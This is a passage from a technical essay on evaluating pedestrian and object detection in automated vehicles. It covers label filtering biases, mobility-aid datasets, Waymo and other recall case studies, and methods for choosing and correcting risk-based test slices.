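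Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled only people whose boxes covered at least 6,000 pixels, about a fifth of the people in the six datasets. A minimum area excludes children at shorter distances than adults. A child 1.2 metres tall with the same proportions as a 1.7-metre adult fills half the area at the same distance, and drops below the limit at about 70% of the distance at which the adult does. The labelled children are therefore closer on average than the labelled adults, so comparing the two groups is misleading unless the tester matches them by distance.

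Datasets also commonly filter objects by laser returns. nuScenes discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points because the objects were probably hidden or far away. Waymo excludes boxes without lidar points from the evaluation and assigns a second difficulty level to boxes with one to five points and others marked as hard. The main ranking includes both levels, but results for "Level 1" alone leave out the objects with the fewest laser points.

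Whether an object is labelled can also depend on its location. Argoverse 2 has labels only within five metres of the mapped drivable area, so a child running towards the road has no box until they are that close. TruckDrive has a "DontCare" category that includes groups of vehicles in parking lots or beyond lidar range. nuScenes annotators did not box each bicycle in a rack, and the evaluation ignores the racks, which seems reasonable as long as nobody is standing among the bicycles.

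### Datasets of people with mobility aids

The general driving datasets contain so few wheelchair users that a tester may need to look elsewhere. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) reviews two earlier collections. One has over 17,000 images of people in hospitals and other indoor settings, with separate classes for wheelchair users, people pushing them, and people with crutches or walking frames. The other has 5,819 images and includes walking sticks and mobility scooters. This second collection treats the person and the aid as separate objects and pairs them by how close together they are.

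*PMMA* (2026), from Polytechnique Montréal, is larger, with over 28,000 images and nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids. The study tested seven detection and three tracking methods on it. The images come from video at up to 15 frames a second, so 28,000 consecutive frames at the full rate would be only about half an hour.

Even the label "wheelchair" merges different types of chair. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that chairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, while existing datasets label only whether one is present. They collected 467 images used only for testing and trained their classifiers on images from another source. Convolutional networks did well on clean images but worse on strongly blurred ones. The task was to recognise the type of chair, so the results don't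 show how often a road vehicle would fail to detect a person in a wheelchair.

These collections can reveal that a detector fails on wheelchair users. They are less useful for estimating its miss rate in traffic, because their images may differ from the vehicle's in camera, distance and background.

### The case for merging

There are good reasons for broad classes. A vehicle should brake for a person in its path whether that person is an adult, a child or a police officer, so confusing these categories may do no harm. The hierarchical scoring in the previous section uses a similar idea. Very small classes also give unstable scores. Ghilotti and colleagues grouped their labels partly to balance the number of examples, and they argue that dividing vehicles more finely would leave some classes too small to be statistically meaningful. If annotators can't reliably tell two categories apart,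 separate scores would partly measure the annotators' guesses.

However, these are mostly arguments about what the detector should output and how to rank detectors. Even if a detector has a single "pedestrian" class, the tester can report its recall for children by accepting a match of any class, as in the previous section. The tester can't calculate a separate precision for children this way, because a false alarm for "pedestrian" is neither a child nor an adult, but recall is usually more urgent for a safety assessment. A small sample of children makes their recall uncertain, and merging them with 200,000 adults doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

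There is also reason to expect different results within the class. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that detectors do worse on small figures, and children look smaller than adults at the same distance. Needing the same response to both groups is therefore not enough to justify merging their results. The detector should also be about equally likely to find both, and a tester can't know that without measuring them separately.

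### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Another approach is to detect anything that takes up space, whatever it is. The vehicle could then avoid a fallen mattress even if its training data had no labelled mattresses. The results in the previous section are somewhat encouraging, since a lidar detector often produced a box for a rare object that the system then failed to recognise.

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the vehicle into a three-dimensional grid and predicts what, if anything, fills each cell. Fong and colleagues describe two benchmarks built on nuScenes that generate their reference labels largely automatically. The process combines many lidar scans into a denser one, traces lines of sight to work out which cells are occupied, free or out of view, and then fills in gaps.

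The usual scores for this task still depend on classes, though. In the nuScenes occupancy challenge, the software follows simulated rays to the first surface they meet and compares the predicted class there with the correct one. The main score averages over classes, and the velocity error covers only eight of them, with no separate class for wheelchairs or debris. To test obstacle detection alone, a tester would reduce the prediction to "occupied" or "free" and measure how often the system marks wheelchairs, debris and animals as occupied. The test set would still need labels for those objects, even if the detector never uses them. The tester would also need to count false alarms, because a system that brakes for every drifting plastic bag is also hazardous.

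Obstacle detection is also of limited use when the right response depends on what the object is:

- A school bus can stop traffic with a folding stop sign and flashing lights. Another vehicle may have to stop even though its own lane is clear.
- A police officer directing traffic may be standing outside the vehicle's path, but the vehicle still has to follow the officer's signals.
- An ambulance coming up from behind is not an obstacle, yet the vehicle should make way for it.
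- A child on the pavement may call for a lower speed before stepping into the road. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite numerous studies that found children and adults behave differently as pedestrians.
- A pothole, which TruckDrive groups with debris and traffic cones, is a hole in the surface, so a search for occupied space could miss it.

Merged classes also fail to distinguish several safety-critical objects. Ghilotti and colleagues kept emergency vehicles separate because these vehicles can significantly change how other drivers should plan. By that reasoning, school buses and people directing traffic should also have their own categories.

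A system could combine the two methods, using obstacle detection to avoid collisions and finer classes for the cases above. The tester would then need a separate result for each function. The nuScenes dataset can't provide one for ambulances because its 49 ambulance boxes amount to about 25 seconds of a single ambulance in view. Merging them with trucks would produce a score that barely reflects performance on ambulances, so the tester would have to record more ambulances.

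## Learning from recalls and crashes that involved rare objects

Even a carefully relabelled test set covers only the categories someone thought to include. Crashes and recalls reveal some of the missing categories. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, even when the remedy is a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates selected crashes and recommends changes.

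Recall and crash documents often contain enough detail to work out which part of a driving system failed. Detection registers that something is there, classification identifies it, prediction estimates where it will go next, and planning determines how the vehicle responds. Some systems also depend on a human in the driver's seat or at a remote desk.

| Case | Rare object or situation | What failed |
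|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Person walking a bicycle across a road | Classification, prediction, planning and the safety driver |
| Tesla, from 2018 | Stopped emergency vehicles | Late detection or response, and the driver's attention |
| Cruise, 2023 | Articulated bus | Prediction |
| Waymo, 2023 (recall in 2024) | Pickup on tow, facing backwards | Prediction |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Stopped school bus | Prediction and planning |
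| Waymo, January 2026 | Stopped school bus | Remote human |
| Waymo, April 2026 | Flooded road | Planning |
| Waymo, April to November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Classification, planning or both |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Police hand signals | Recognising or obeying the signal |

In most of these cases, the software had detected the object before anything went wrong. Testers can make each case its own data slice, and engineers who follow the ISO 21448 standard would look for the triggering condition behind it.

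### Four earlier cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators reconstructed the software's output and found that it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, or roughly 110 metres away at the vehicle's speed of about 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", switched between the two several times, and later settled briefly on "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

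Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was moving into the vehicle's lane. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, which used up most of the remaining time. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

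The previous section suggested measuring recall for children by counting a box of any class as a detection. By that measure, the Uber system did well in Tempe, but the car still crashed, so a tester would also have to check whether the label and the predicted path stay stable from one frame to the next.

Tesla's crashes with stopped emergency vehicles are closer to detection failures. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a fire truck on a freeway in Culver City, California. The car ahead had changed lanes, and the Tesla sped up. According to the NTSB, its collision warning came about half a second before impact. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 and by 2022 had identified 16 crashes at emergency or road-maintenance scenes. The car issued a collision warning before impact in most of them and braked automatically in about half, so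 it often detected the obstacle, but too late to avoid the crash.

Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 therefore strengthened the checks on driver attention. Further crashes followed, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy had worked.

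In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which bends in the middle, at about 10 mph in San Francisco. The car had detected both halves of the bus before the rear half blocked its view of the front. Cruise explained that its software kept predicting the rear half's motion from the expected path of the hidden front half, and the car braked too late. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

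In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. The company recalled its software on 444 vehicles in February 2024. It attributed both collisions to the software incorrectly predicting the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. Even if a detector placed a perfect box around the pickup, with the correct orientation, the prediction could still be wrong, because vehicles normally travel in the direction they face.

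The second collision also illustrates a risk of fleets. Two copies of the same software are much more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake with an odd-looking load.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had long included features to keep its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After this release, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

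The software could make this mistake only after recognising the bus as a priority vehicle, so a test of how well it detected school buses would not have exposed the problem. Results from an earlier release would not have exposed it either, because the features that gave way to buses had caused no such incidents before. The relevant test was to run the complete new software on replayed encounters with stopped school buses.

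Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known incident was on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, which was documented in a media report. The vehicle stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that single media report.

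Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on its vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to the Austin school district in Texas that software updates were in place. The district replied two weeks later with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). The district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, the vehicle drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

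Those five passes show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but not that the fix failed, because vehicles were still receiving it until 17 November. The district asked the company to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the update. It knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

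The next well-documented failure had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened:

1. The Waymo vehicle stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
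3. The Waymo vehicle sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The assistant answered "No".
6. The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The software responded correctly at first, but the human then gave it a wrong answer. The November fix changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, and there is no obvious reason it would have prevented this failure. Waymo would also have missed the failure if it had tested only the software. To catch it, a test would have to include the remote assistants, with the same images and time pressure they have at work.

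On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district in its opening notice but keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

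Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. Waymo finished replacing the faulty release after only about two months of wide use, and nearly a year then passed before the query. More incidents could have occurred after the fix than before it, even if the weekly rate had fallen. The finding does establish that the update did not end the illegal passes. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

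### Flooded roads, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's next recall concerned flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the vehicle detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was in planning, so a detector with high recall for flooded roads would not have prevented it.

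The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), notes that the company was still developing the final remedy. An ODD restriction can protect people much sooner than a software fix, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur.

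On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo responded with freeway restrictions and operational changes. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both.

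The update addressed both causes and made vehicles slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. But eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In another incident, a vehicle briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police running a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

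On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall has no final remedy yet, so the vehicles are staying off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents.

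A single "closed freeway lane" slice would cover several different situations. In these incidents, some vehicles drove past a sign at a ramp, others drove between cones, and one tried to get past a rolling police roadblock. A good result on one kind of closure is weak evidence about the others. The repeated incidents don't prove the June update made no difference, because the figures don't include how many closures the fleet handled correctly before and after it.

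The other November recall concerned vehicles that failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected this fault when it filed the recall. The failure could still occur if the detector found every officer, because the vehicle must also interpret the officer's gesture and its planner must let that gesture override a green light.

### How a fleet can be safer overall and worse in one slice

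Waymo says its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a claim that Rivers reports alongside the November recalls. The company published similar figures during the school bus case. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes it as saying its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer.

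Such figures can be correct even if the vehicles are much worse than humans in a rare situation. Suppose that over a certain amount of driving, human drivers would have 1,000 serious crashes, one of them at a stopped school bus. These invented numbers show how a robotaxi fleet could compare on the same trips:

| Serious crashes | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At stopped school buses | 1 | 10 |
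| Everywhere else | 999 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

The robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but ten times as many at school buses. Without the school bus crashes, the total would drop to 40, and the overall reduction would rise only from 95% to 96%. The average hides these crashes in the same way it hid the missed wheelchair users in the first section.

The actual school bus defect was even less visible in the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions from it, so the number of illegal passes could have doubled without changing the crash rate.

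A crash total can also include crashes that are weak evidence about perception. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The crash counts in the statistics, but if the SUV hid the child until the last moment, better recall for children might not have prevented it. A lower speed near the school might have prevented it.

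To judge a slice, a tester needs the number of failures and the number of encounters. NHTSA estimated that Waymo vehicles drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so this rate doesn't show how often an encounter with a stopped bus led to a citation. The citations would represent 0.1% of encounters if the fleet had encountered 12,000 stopped buses in that time, but 5% if it had encountered 240.

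In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo assessed safety around these buses, and what rules determined when the software or a remote assistant could decide to proceed. Anyone judging a slice test could start with the same questions.

### Judging by total harm or by one slice

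Waymo has a serious case for judging by total harm. If its vehicles crash far less often than human drivers, taking them off the road means more human driving and probably more injuries, including to children. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January were ordinary cars, and Waymo's Safety Board considered human passing rates before deciding on the recall.

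The invented numbers above help show when this argument works. Suppose a third of all serious crashes, including all those at school buses, happened during the hours of the district's requested suspension, which add up to just over eight a day. If humans drove every trip in those hours, serious crashes would rise from 50 to about 360 in total. Judged by total harm, the suspension would be a mistake, even if robotaxis were ten times worse at school buses.

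But if robotaxis avoided only the encounters with school buses and humans handled those, the total would drop from 50 to 41, and fixing the defect would lower it further. So concern for total harm is a reason to repair a bad slice, or restrict driving in it, whenever that is possible without giving up the benefits elsewhere. Waymo has done this with its restrictions on flooded roads and freeways. School buses are harder to avoid than freeways because they stop on ordinary streets.

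One can also object to adding up harms in this way at all. The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who accused Waymo of gambling with children's lives: "They say they like the odds, but it is not their gamble to make." Most of the passengers and road users who benefit from fewer crashes are not the children getting off the bus. Those children's parents cannot tell from a low total whether the risk to their children has gone up.

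Regulators can act on one slice because US recall law concerns defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and a good record elsewhere does not exempt a company from fixing such a defect. From a single video and the number of miles the fleet drove, NHTSA also considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Because every vehicle runs much the same software, a fault that appears once can recur in any of them under the same circumstances.

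California's regulators applied similar reasoning to freeways when they called Waymo's operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. They did not wait for a worker to be hurt. This seems right for rare slices, because many people may be hurt before there are enough crashes to analyse.

### Why recalls are a biased sample

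A list of recalls is a useful source of slices to test, but it is an unreliable basis for estimating how often each kind of failure occurs, because whether an incident becomes known depends heavily on local monitoring. The Verge Today suggests that Austin accounts for most of the known school bus incidents partly because the city had recently put a camera on every stop arm. Districts without cameras may have had similar incidents that nobody recorded. Citations are also a weak measure of improvement because they depend on local cameras and police.

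Comparing companies by their number of recalls is also unreliable. Waymo appears often in this section partly because it has thousands of driverless vehicles on public roads, which encounter more rare situations than a smaller fleet would. A company that monitors its fleet closely will also find more defects to report. None of the cases here involved a vehicle failing to detect a wheelchair user. The vehicles may detect wheelchair users well or seldom encounter them, or the failures may have gone unreported.

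The small number of pure detection misses in the list warrants similar caution. When a vehicle stops for a bus and then drives on, its logs contain the bus, the stop and the decision to proceed, so an engineer can search for similar events. But if a detector misses a person and the vehicle happens not to hit them, the log may contain no trace of the person. To find such a miss, an engineer needs a second record to compare with the detector's output, such as boxes drawn by human annotators or data from a sensor that did register the person.

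## Choosing the slices to test

Incident records cover only the failures that somebody noticed. To build a fuller list of slices, a tester can work through five steps:

1. Collect candidates from the ODD description, hazard analysis, known sensor weaknesses, incident records and language-model prompts.
2. Write each slice as a rule that software can apply.
3. Run the rules over the data to tag the frames or objects in each slice.
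4. Check a sample of the tags by hand.
5. Rank the slices by risk and spend the testing budget accordingly.

### Where candidates come from

The ODD description is a natural starting point. The ISO 34503 standard arranges ODD conditions in a tree, with branches for fixed features such as road type, temporary conditions such as weather, and moving objects such as pedestrians. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) combines part of this tree with its own additions to get 232 concepts, including 55 road markings and 12 weather conditions. Such a tree helps testers avoid overlooking conditions such as sleet, but it doesn't show which conditions are dangerous.

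Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to its causes. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers several methods, including system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers list control actions that would be dangerous, such as not braking for a pedestrian, and then look for circumstances that could cause them. If a parked van could hide the pedestrian until it is too late to brake, "pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles" becomes a slice to test. The review also names foreseeable misuse and sensor limits as sources of hazardous scenarios. A camera's obvious limits are darkness and low sun.

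### What makes pedestrians hard to detect

Studies of detector failures can make these candidates more precise. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset gives the positions of 17 points on each body, such as knees and eyes, so the researchers could define slices with geometric rules. For example, they classed a view as "side" if the person faced 60 to 120 degrees away from the vehicle. The table shows the average differences at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

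| Slice | Compared with | Increase in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ankle, knee or hip | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Hidden eye, ear or nose | Same feature visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Side view | Back view | 6.3 |
| Side view | Front view | 3.0 |

Side views matter because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road. The differences kept the same direction when the researchers excluded people under 110 pixels tall, so small figures alone don't explain them. The results for body joints are harder to interpret because a hidden knee often means that much of the body is hidden, and the study didn't separate the two effects.

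The detectors also varied widely. A hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 6.8 points for Cascade R-CNN and by 33.5 for YOLOv12-X. A tester can borrow slices from such a study but has to measure the miss rates again for each detector.

### The RISC protocol

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) describes the Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC) protocol, which goes from a language-model prompt to a test report in six steps: collect safety concerns, turn them into slices, write the slices as machine-readable rules, tag the data, select the frames with the highest risk scores, and report the results along with any slices that had too few frames.

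Each slice gets a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Exposure here means how plausible the condition is in the ODD, and overreliance is the risk that a good average leads people to trust the system too much. High detectability has to mean an easy condition, since dividing by it lowers the weight. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, plus an optional term for warning signs such as low detector confidence:

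r(x) = w₁z₁(x) + … + wₖzₖ(x) + λu(x)

Here z is 1 if frame x belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't, u is the warning sign, and λ sets how much u counts.

Hüger asked the language model GPT-5.5 Thinking for 15 to 25 candidate slices that were relevant to pedestrian detection in German cities and that simple signals could approximate. Hüger then cut the list by hand to six and set their weights by judgement. The final list has no slice for pedestrian crossings because the available signals could not tag it reliably. This is a weakness of tagging with simple signals, since crossings are where a vehicle should most expect pedestrians.

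Hüger applied the rules to 1,000 frames from the Zenseact dataset and compared three ways of choosing 200 of them: at random, by a simple hand-written heuristic, and by risk score. The table omits the heuristic.

| Slice | Tagging rule | Weight | All 1,000 frames | Random 200 | Top 200 by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by a vehicle | Person box near or overlapping a vehicle box | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
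| Night | Low brightness, many dark pixels | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | Small person box | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | Many bright pixels, high contrast | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | Number of person boxes | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | Least sharp 10% of frames | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Of the frames selected by risk scores, 98.5% belonged to a risk slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 35.0% of those selected by the heuristic and 34.0% of those selected at random.

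### How much of the gain comes from the ranking

Most of this gain follows from how the measure works. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice and had a risk score of zero, so they could not count toward the measure even if the detector missed pedestrians in them. If all 366 remaining frames contained a miss, random selection would still average only 36.6%.

A random set of 200 would contain about 73 frames that belong to a slice. The 34.0% result means 68 frames counted, or about 93% of those 73. The risk-ranked set reached 98.5%, which is 2.9 times as high. Leaving out frames that could not count contributed a factor of 2.7, and a higher chance of a miss in the frames that could count contributed a factor of only about 1.06. A fairer baseline would draw 200 frames at random from the 366 with a tag and probably score about 93%.

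The ranking had little room to do better because the detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set. Almost any frame with several people in it would contain a miss. Hüger used the smallest version of YOLOv8 with an input size of 640 pixels, while the dataset's camera images are 3,848 pixels wide, so pedestrians shrank about sixfold. Ranking might help more with a better detector, whose misses are harder to find, but this experiment doesn't test that.

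Hüger describes the figures as a measure of how productive the audit was, not as an unbiased estimate of robustness. Finding more failures is useful for a team that can inspect only 200 frames.

Ranking also can't add frames that the pool lacks. The pool had only two night frames, and the risk-ranked set included both. The set included none of the pool's three glare frames. A frame with only glare scores 0.11, so it ranks below any frame with a small pedestrian, which scores 0.15. The simple heuristic picked all five night and glare frames.

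The number of night frames is suspiciously low. Alibeigi and colleagues report almost 20,000 night scenes among the dataset's 100,000 frames, so a random thousand should contain about 200. Either Hüger's thousand came mostly from daytime, or the brightness rule missed well-lit streets at night. The dataset records the sun's elevation for every frame, which would have provided an independent check.

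### Tags that depend on the detector under test

Three of the six rules (hidden pedestrians, small pedestrians and crowds) used boxes from the same detector that Hüger was testing. If the detector misses everyone in a frame, none of these three rules can tag it, and its risk score is zero unless the frame is also dark, blurred or full of glare. The procedure therefore tends to exclude the frames where the detector fails most completely.

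The results are consistent with this problem. The miss rate was 87.3% in the risk-ranked set and 95.5% in the random set, even though the risk-ranked set was supposed to be harder. Hüger attributes the difference partly to the risk-ranked set having more frames in which the detector found at least one person.

The bias is even worse if a tester tags individual objects this way, because a slice made up of small pedestrians that the detector found has a miss rate of zero by definition.

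*Occlusion for Free* (2026), which presents a method for recognising partly hidden pedestrians from a single camera, gives a sense of the effect's size with a better detector. On KITTI, the detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones, so the detected pedestrians were an easier sample. When the researchers used the annotators' boxes for all 709 pedestrians instead, the method's score fell from 0.909 to 0.888, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop is small, but a detector that misses most pedestrians could distort the results much more.

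Tags are safer when they come from annotators, another sensor or recording data such as the time. For example, the Zenseact dataset lists the number of annotated pedestrians in each frame, so a tester could find crowds without using any detector. For unlabelled data, a tester could use a second detector, though it may miss some of the same people as the detector being tested.

### Checking and correcting the tags

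Independent tags can still be wrong. Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise their 232 concepts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best recall, 0.73, so it missed more than a quarter of the images. GPT-4o did about as well, but its recall fell to 0.40 when the prompt was a single long list of concepts. Ünal and colleagues consider the models' recall too low for use in a moving vehicle but good enough for offline work that people review. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

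*Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes using similar models to measure which ODD features a set of unlabelled images covers. A tester who does this should check the tags before collecting more data, because an apparent gap may only mean that the model missed the feature.

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues tagged pedestrians with CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, and checked 60 examples of each tag by hand. The "young" tag was right 69% of the time on one road dataset, 56% on another and 42% on a railway dataset.

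Like wrong labels, wrong tags usually make a weak slice look better. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the images of women wearing hats. When CLIP's tags were used to select those images, the measured error was 38%.

If the tester knows how often the tags are right, a formula can correct for some of this. Suppose a "child" tag is right with probability a and an "adult" tag with probability b, and the measured miss rates in the two tagged groups are m₁ and m₂. Then:

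miss rate for real children = [b × m₁ − (1 − a) × m₂] / (a + b − 1)

On the railway dataset, 42% of the examples labeled "children" were children (a = 0.42), and 97% of those labeled "adults" were adults (b = 0.97). If a detector missed 50% of children and 10% of adults, its measured miss rates would be 26.8% for "children" and 11.2% for "adults". The formula recovers the true 50% from these rates. But estimating a from 60 examples gives a standard error of about 0.06, and an estimate one standard error too low or too high (0.36 or 0.48) would change the formula's result to 57% or 45%.

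In the hat example, the correction raised the estimated error from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true error of 69%. It can also overshoot. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was 69%, while the true error was 51%.

The formula assumes that tagging errors are unrelated to the tested model's errors, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they are sometimes related. A child in deep shadow may be hard for both CLIP and the detector to recognize. If CLIP tags such children as adults, the corrected miss rate for children will be too low.

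### Slices that are too broad or too narrow

A slice can be tagged perfectly and still give a misleading result. Researchers often compare pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons dataset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) found that distant people dominate this subset and that it leaves out some people standing directly in front of the car.

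They proposed a narrower slice of clearly visible people within braking distance. For a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, they calculated a braking distance of 22 metres, at which a 1.7-metre adult appears about 190 pixels tall. Only 348 people fell within this slice, compared with 1,269 who were clearly visible but farther away.

The detectors ranked differently on the new slice. Of four designs, each trained 11 times, MDLA-UP-34 had the second-best average miss rate on the reasonable subset, at 10.5%, and FPN-ResNet-50 had the worst, at 11.6%. For nearby people, when only false alarms unrelated to a pedestrian were counted, FPN-ResNet-50 was second-best at 1.9% and MDLA-UP-34 was worst at 2.8%.

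However, the 190-pixel rule, like the minimum box sizes discussed earlier, is biased against children. It leaves out a child 1.2 metres tall between about 15.5 and 22 metres away. The limit also depends on speed. At 60 km/h, the same formula gives a braking distance of 61 metres, at which an adult is about 70 pixels tall. A rule in metres, using lidar to measure distance, would avoid the bias against children.

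Narrowing a slice quickly reduces the number of examples in it. *Occlusion for Free* split its pedestrians by distance to make sure that hidden people weren't simply farther away. Between 5 and 10 metres, it had 26 detections of heavily hidden pedestrians, but they came from only ten people. Combining conditions makes this worse because each added condition creates more possible slices with fewer examples in each. Before adding a condition, a tester should ask whether it would change what engineers do about a failure, and count the distinct people or objects left in the slice.

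### Ranking slices by risk

Language models seem much better at suggesting slices than at ranking them. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on industrial risk assessments under ISO 26262. The models usually identified who was at risk, but often left out important context such as a slope or the distance to the car ahead. GPT-5.5 was the best at rating the overall safety level, but its macro-averaged F1 was only 0.261, compared with 0.171 for a handful of simple rules.

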